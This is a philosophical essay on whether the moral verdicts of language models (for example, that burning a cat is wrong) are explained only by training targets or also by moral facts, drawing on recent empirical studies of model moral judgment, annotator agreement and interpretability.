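A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it text from books, websites and other sources, and adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word (or part of a word). People write a lot about cruelty, and most of them condemn it. A model that predicts their writing well will therefore tend to continue a sentence about burning cats with words of condemnation.

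After this stage, which developers call pretraining, a model can continue a torturer's diary as readily as a sermon. Developers then tune it to give answers people want. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. In another, a model rates the answers using principles that people wrote. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, point out that both methods reward answers that sound ethically appropriate to the rater, and so encourage talk of human rights and universal principles.

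Many researchers expected that giving a machine any moral understanding would take much more than pretraining and tuning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall proposals to program moral theory directly into a system or to find some equivalent of the way children learn morality. They think pretraining and tuning were enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning.

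Some deny that language models reason about morality at all. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM that language models generate their answers "by predicting the most plausible continuation of a prompt". Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes the moral statements of current models as mere predictions of words, for purposes such as satisfying the user. On this view, a model's training target fully explains its verdict. The target is whatever the developers adjust the system to produce, whether the next word of a text, a human label, or a high reward score.

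Whether a model reasons is a separate question from what explains its moral verdicts. A model trained in the same way will answer that Paris is the capital of France. It does so because it learned to predict text in which people say this, but people say this because Paris is the capital. The fact about Paris therefore belongs in a full explanation of the answer, whether or not the model understands what a capital is. Similarly, the training target can explain a moral verdict without ruling out that moral facts also help explain it.

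### Four links in the explanation

We can divide the explanation of the verdict about the cat into four links:

1. The verdict: the model's answer that burning the cat is wrong.
2. The training target: the text and ratings that the developers adjusted the model to match.
3. The human judgments behind the target: what the writers and raters thought about cruelty.
4. Whatever those judgments respond to: the cat's pain, the children's motives and, perhaps, the wrongness of what they do.

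Training text and ratings correctly explain why an AI system judges cruelty to be wrong. If the developers had rewarded the opposite answer, they would probably have got it. But this explanation is incomplete, because developers can train a model to match any text and any ratings. To explain why the system answers "wrong" and not "fine", we also have to know why the text and ratings condemned cruelty. Similarly, a pupil may write that seven eights are 56 because the teacher gives marks for that answer. To explain why the teacher gives marks for 56 and not 54, we have to mention a fact about multiplication, or at least about how many chairs there are in seven rows of eight.

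The third link leads to the human raters, and the fourth raises the dispute about the onlooker again. The raters read about the cat, imagined its pain and reacted as their upbringing had taught them to. If the cruelty explains their reaction better than the wrongness does, it also better explains the model's verdict, but if the wrongness helps to explain their reaction, it helps to explain the verdict too, just as a proton helps to explain what the physicist writes in his notebook. Including the AI system makes the explanation longer but gives neither side a new argument at the fourth link.

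Lu reports a proposal by Klincewicz and Frank about how people could most easily accept a model's advice as genuine moral judgments. They recommend combining antirealism about moral facts with the views that moral statements are still true or false and that someone can make them without being motivated by them. This stance requires the least of the model, which needs neither feelings nor any contact with moral properties. Lu notes that the stance may be incorrect even though it is convenient for users.

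The third link is less uniform than the list suggests. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated 100 moral dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less about which decision was preferable, scoring 0.32 for one set of decisions and about 0.36 for another. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, so a system trained on such labels would, in many cases, learn a verdict that one of the three annotators had rejected.

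These scores also bear on the fourth link, because the annotators saw the same benefits but weighed them differently. A critic can say that they agreed about a natural fact but disagreed about the moral verdict. A realist can answer that the cases were chosen to be hard, and that people who disagree about a hard dilemma may still agree that burning cats is wrong.

### Changing the labels

If raters had rewarded approval of cruelty, the tuned model would probably have approved of burning the cat, even though the act would have been just as wrong. This seems to show that the model's verdict depends on the raters' labels and that the act's wrongness does not help explain it.

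But the same is true of particle detectors. Suppose physicists train a network to recognise particles by the signals they leave, and someone swaps the labels "proton" and "electron" in the training data. The network will then classify protons as electrons. Protons still help explain the outputs of a network trained on the correct labels. They caused many of the signals in its training data, the physicists labelled those signals "proton" because protons had caused them, and another proton causes the signal that the network is now classifying.

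Swapping the labels changes the second link but not the facts, so it shows only that labels influence verdicts, which no one doubted. Changing the facts instead, as in Sturgeon's counterfactual test, would raise the same difficulty he faced with the onlooker, because the cruelty would disappear along with the wrongness.

Physicists can also check their labels by firing a beam of known composition through the detector, whereas a developer who doubts a moral label can only ask for more moral judgments. But this difference between physics and ethics is familiar, and we don't learn of it by imagining that somebody changed the labels.

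### A thousand labelled cases

A system's verdicts can differ from the labels it was trained on, from its annotators' opinions, and from the moral truth, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose annotators read descriptions of 1,000 acts. In 500 of them someone cheats another person for money, and in the other 500 nobody does anything objectionable. We stipulate that the first 500 acts are wrong and the others are not. The developers then train a system that is good at finding general patterns but too simple to memorise individual cases.

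In the first version, the annotators judge every case correctly, but a clerical error flips 100 of their labels at random, about 50 in each group. About 450 of the acts of cheating are still labeled "wrong", and about 50 are now labeled "not wrong". The descriptions don't indicate which labels were flipped, so the system fits its training labels best by giving every case the more common label in its group. It therefore labels all 500 acts of cheating "wrong" and the rest "not wrong". Its answers differ from 100 of the training labels, and in each of those cases they match the annotators' original judgment.

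The second version has no clerical fault, but in 100 of the cheating cases the victim is a foreigner, and all the annotators wrongly approve. The system learns that cheating is wrong except when the victim is a foreigner.

| | Verdicts that match the labels | Verdicts that match the annotators' opinions | Verdicts that match the stipulated moral facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels flipped at random | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
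| 100 errors shared by all annotators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The first row shows that a system can depart from its labels even though it was trained to match them. To explain why it condemns an act of cheating that was labeled "not wrong", we have to cite the general pattern in the annotators' judgments. So an explanation that reaches the third link can account for verdicts that we would predict incorrectly from the individual labels.

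The system recovers the moral truth in the first version only because the annotators knew it. Averaging out random errors recovers the annotators' consensus, whether or not it is correct. If they had approved of cheating and condemned everything else, the system would have filtered out the errors just as well and reached the opposite verdicts.

In the second version, the system would get a perfect score on any test marked by the same annotators. Nothing in the descriptions or the labels identifies the 100 approvals as mistakes. A reader who thinks there is nothing wrong with cheating foreigners would conclude from the same data that the system had learned morality perfectly. We can call the approvals mistakes only because we stipulated the moral facts, so the example can't show that moral facts exist.

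Critics made a related complaint about Delphi, an early system trained on a large collection of people's ethical judgments. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), they objected that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo, which doesn't make it correct. The objection is sound, though a defender of Delphi could reply that researchers can build a system to describe what people think without claiming that those people are right.

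Researchers can discover errors that all the annotators share for some kinds of label. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes posts in which models detected moral language but no human annotator did. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. But the expert was judging whether a text expresses a moral concern, which a careful reader can settle by looking at the words. An expert who reviewed the 100 approvals of cheating would be adding another moral judgment.

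A system trained on more than these 1,000 cases might still correct its annotators. For example, if it had also learned from many books in which people condemn cheating anyone, including foreigners, it might condemn all 500 acts. This correction would resemble a person's search for reflective equilibrium, and it would be an improvement by most people's standards. But it would come from other human judgments, so the dispute about what explains those judgments would remain.

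This kind of correction works best where the truth is systematic. A model that has learned most of a railway timetable can fill in a missing arrival time because the trains follow a pattern. Queloz (2025) argues that normative domains may not be systematic in this way, because values conflict. If so, a moral verdict that breaks the pattern isn't always a mistake, and a model that corrects it may be discarding a true judgment.

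### Agreement between models

Models from different companies often give similar moral verdicts. *Analyzing Moral Foundation Priorities in Large Language Models with a Multi-Framework Approach* (Coleman, 2025) reports that six leading models all gave high priority to caring for others and preventing harm. The online essay *could we find evidence for moral realism* suggests that if AI systems built in different ways came to agree on certain moral claims, this would be some evidence for those claims and for moral realism. But it adds that their agreement might only reflect human data they share.

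That concession greatly affects how much evidence agreement among systems provides. Suppose five systems each give the right verdict nine times in ten, whether the act in question is wrong or not, and we start out thinking a certain act is as likely to be wrong as not. If one system condemns it, the odds that it is wrong become 9 to 1. If all five condemn it and their errors are independent, the odds rise to 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 59,049 to 1. But if all five learned from the same annotators and make exactly the same mistakes, the odds are still 9 to 1. In the second version of the example above, another four systems trained on the same labels would also approve of cheating foreigners.

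Current models are probably somewhere between these extremes. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 short moral questions to people and to models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human annotators on 88 or 89 per cent of the questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so if the models departed from the majority independently, any two would agree on about 80 per cent of the questions. They actually agreed on about 91 per cent.

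When one of these models disagrees with the majority of annotators, the others tend to disagree with the majority too. Shared training data and similar tuning could explain this. It could also be that some questions are close calls, on which anyone might depart from the majority, or that the models are sometimes right where most of the annotators were wrong. In any case, agreement among three such models should persuade us much less than agreement among three independent judges.

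Agreement would be more impressive between systems that had not learned from human moral writing. Even then, as the essay acknowledges, they might agree because cooperation helps almost any intelligent creature get what it wants. A commenter on the essay adds that if AI systems became excellent moral philosophers, their arguments should interest us more than how many of them agreed. This seems right, because we can assess an argument without knowing how reliable its source is.

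### Moral concepts inside the models

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model between its training and its verdict. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. When a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, the team took the average position for stories about care, subtracted the average for other stories, and used the difference as the model's "care" direction.

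The researchers then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. Posts labelled with a given foundation tended to lie further along the corresponding direction. This structure was present after pretraining, and tuning altered parts of it. Pushing a model's internal state along one of the directions while it was answering shifted its moral answers in predictable ways.

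Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found something similar in three models that had only been pretrained. He used six foundations, adding liberty, and looked for the direction that best separated sentences about each one from matched neutral sentences. He then compared the directions on a measure that is 1 if they are all the same, which would mean the model represents only that a text is about morality, and 0 if they are at right angles, which would mean it represents the six foundations as unrelated. The average was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts.

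He found no sign that the models grouped the foundations as the theory predicts, with those that protect individuals on one side and those that bind groups together on the other. He concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the text on which the models trained. But his test could hardly have detected the predicted grouping, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result could have occurred by chance one time in ten. His data set was also small, with 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, written by another language model.

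Both studies count against the idea that a model just looks up a stored answer. Something in the network corresponds to care or fairness, and at least in the study by Yu and colleagues, it affects the answers. This helps explain how the training target leads to the verdict, much as the onlooker's moral sensibility helps explain how her upbringing leads to her judgment. Neither study claims that the models detect moral facts, and neither result would support that claim, because a model can represent things that don't exist. A model trained on enough folklore would presumably have a direction for witchcraft too.

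The experiment in which Yu and colleagues pushed the models along these directions has the same limits as swapping the labels. It shows that an intermediate step influences the verdict. If a surgeon could make the physicist think "proton" by stimulating his brain, we would learn something about his brain, but this wouldn't show that protons have nothing to do with what he normally thinks.

### The reasons that models give

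Kasat and colleagues asked 13 models about six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. They had other models sort the more than 600 answers using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. At Kohlberg's lowest stages, people think about punishment and self-interest. At stage 4 they appeal to rules and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of human adults reason mostly at stage 4, and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' answers, 10 per cent were at stage 4 and 86 per cent at stages 5 and 6.

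Some models also justified their choices with high-minded principles, but the actions they chose fitted a lower stage. Under the researchers' hypothesis, which they call "moral ventriloquism", models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral thought during tuning without the development that normally produces it. The researchers don't claim to have settled whether models really reason morally, and they think no study of behaviour alone could.

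The mismatch between justification and choice is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The distribution of the answers is weaker evidence, because a model has no childhood and we shouldn't expect its answers to be distributed like those of people at various points in their development. The researchers also find it suspicious that each model's answers stay at almost the same stage across all six dilemmas. But this consistency is in the kind of justification, not the verdict, and a moral philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six cases too. The type of tuning had no statistically significant independent effect on the stage of the answers, so it remains unproven that tuning is responsible.

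The hypothesis, if correct, concerns the relation between a verdict and the reasons given for it. People also give reasons that had nothing to do with how they reached their verdicts. The onlooker might quote a principle she heard in a sermon, although the cat's cries led her to her judgment. Her judgment would still need an explanation, which might or might not include the wrongness of the act.

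Machidon and colleagues compared the reasons that people and models give for the same verdicts. For the questions about everyday wrongdoing, people and models chose from ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35, although they usually agreed on the verdict. The researchers conclude that agreement with people's verdicts is not enough to show that a model shares their values.

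Their conclusion is reasonable, but the figure of 0.35 is less striking given that the overlap between two people was only 0.42. The overlap of 0.69 between the three leading models is more remarkable. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, whereas these models' stated reasons were much the same. The researchers add that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, and that they used the human majority for comparison, "not as moral ground truth".

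This bears on the third link because a label usually records a rater's verdict but not the reason for it. Two raters may both condemn a broken promise, one for the harm and the other for the breach of trust. A system that learns from their labels may pick up either pattern, or another that fits the same cases. The difference between these patterns will appear only in cases where they lead to different verdicts, as with the rival principles for the hospital cases.

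### What the verdicts respond to

One way to find such cases is to change one feature of a dilemma at a time. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) does this with 302 dilemmas and 22 models. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer stressed the good consequences of breaking the rule against killing, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with members of the reader's family. To allow for the effects of wording, they asked each question in several forms and many times.

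Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted by about 12 points when the victims were close to them, about 10 when the suffering was vivid, and about 8 when the consequences were made explicit. For most models, making the consequences explicit had the largest effect. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond as they did to the changes.

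The survey is small, but it suggests that training doesn't simply copy people's sensitivities into the model. An explanation of the model's verdicts therefore has to include the training process as well as the human judgments behind it. The fact that the verdicts vary with the details of the case doesn't support realism, since natural differences between the cases may explain the variation, as with the onlooker.

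The study also doesn't establish which of the changes should have made a difference. If it matters morally that the hostages are your family, a model that ignores this is overlooking a relevant fact, and if it doesn't matter, the people in the survey were biased. Zhu and Lazar mention research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral verdicts by more than 30 per cent. This is probably a failure, but the researchers relied on their own moral judgment in calling the details irrelevant.

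### Expert rubrics and "moral facts"

Zhu and Lazar themselves take a favourable view of the models. They start from MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers have written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Other researchers had scored models' free-form answers against these rubrics, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, so they had the models write rubrics too.

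On 100 cases, the rubrics from three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' free-form answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent. The models' rubrics also contained many considerations that the philosophers left out. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier studies suggested.

Giving both sides the same task is fairer. But the measure may be generous, because four much smaller models scored nearly as well, between 81 and 86 per cent. Another language model did the marking by checking whether each of the philosophers' points appeared somewhere in the tested model's list. Listing the considerations that bear on a case takes knowledge, but it is only part of reaching a good verdict, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge.

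Zhu and Lazar write that models can identify "moral facts" and convert them into moral considerations. They mean morally relevant facts about the case, such as that a patient is dying or that a nurse has made a promise. In the dispute with Harman, these count as natural facts that serve as base facts, not as moral facts, so a reader who comes to the paper from Harman could easily misunderstand it. The finding that models are good at noticing such facts is not evidence for or against realism, and the paper doesn't claim that it is.

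### Systems that go beyond human judgments

Some AI systems have learned things that nobody taught them. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, with AlphaGo and its successors. Observers explained Deep Blue's success by its enormous calculations and the rules people had given it for evaluating positions. The later Go programs improved by playing against themselves and found strategies that professional players later studied. It became natural to explain their play by saying that they understood Go.

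Lu proposes that we might one day reason about morality in the same way. He would credit a system with an ethics of its own if three capacities explained its behaviour better than rules or training imposed from outside. The system would have to work out moral principles for itself, form intentions based on them, and revise those principles when it found them inconsistent. He thinks current models lack all three capacities. His proposal is itself an inference to the best explanation, but its conclusion is about the system's capacities, and Lu says explicitly that it leaves open whether there are moral facts.

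The Go programs could improve without human advice because the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. A program that played badly lost, so its training signal depended on which strategies work. Moral verdicts can't be scored in a comparable way. If a system argued with itself about whether burning cats is wrong, a person or a model would have to decide which side had won.

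*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes training a small language model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model argued about each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs and chose the better argument in each pair. The program rewarded the answers that won most often. Training therefore relied on the model's own judgments of argument quality and used no human verdicts on the dilemmas. Human judgments still influenced the model's, since it had learned from human text what a good argument looks like.

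The training made the model more decisive. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of the difficult cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But in another test, using disputes that people had posted online, it sided with the person telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, almost unchanged from 45. It also became somewhat more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. When asked to pick the moral of a fable, it chose correctly 53.4 per cent of the time, down from 56.5.

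So the model learned to produce arguments that it rated highly, and its verdicts became more stable but no more valid. The researchers count a verdict as valid if it stands up to the user's assumptions and matches the accepted moral of the fable. That is a sensible standard for testing a model, but it relies on morals that people have assigned to the fables.
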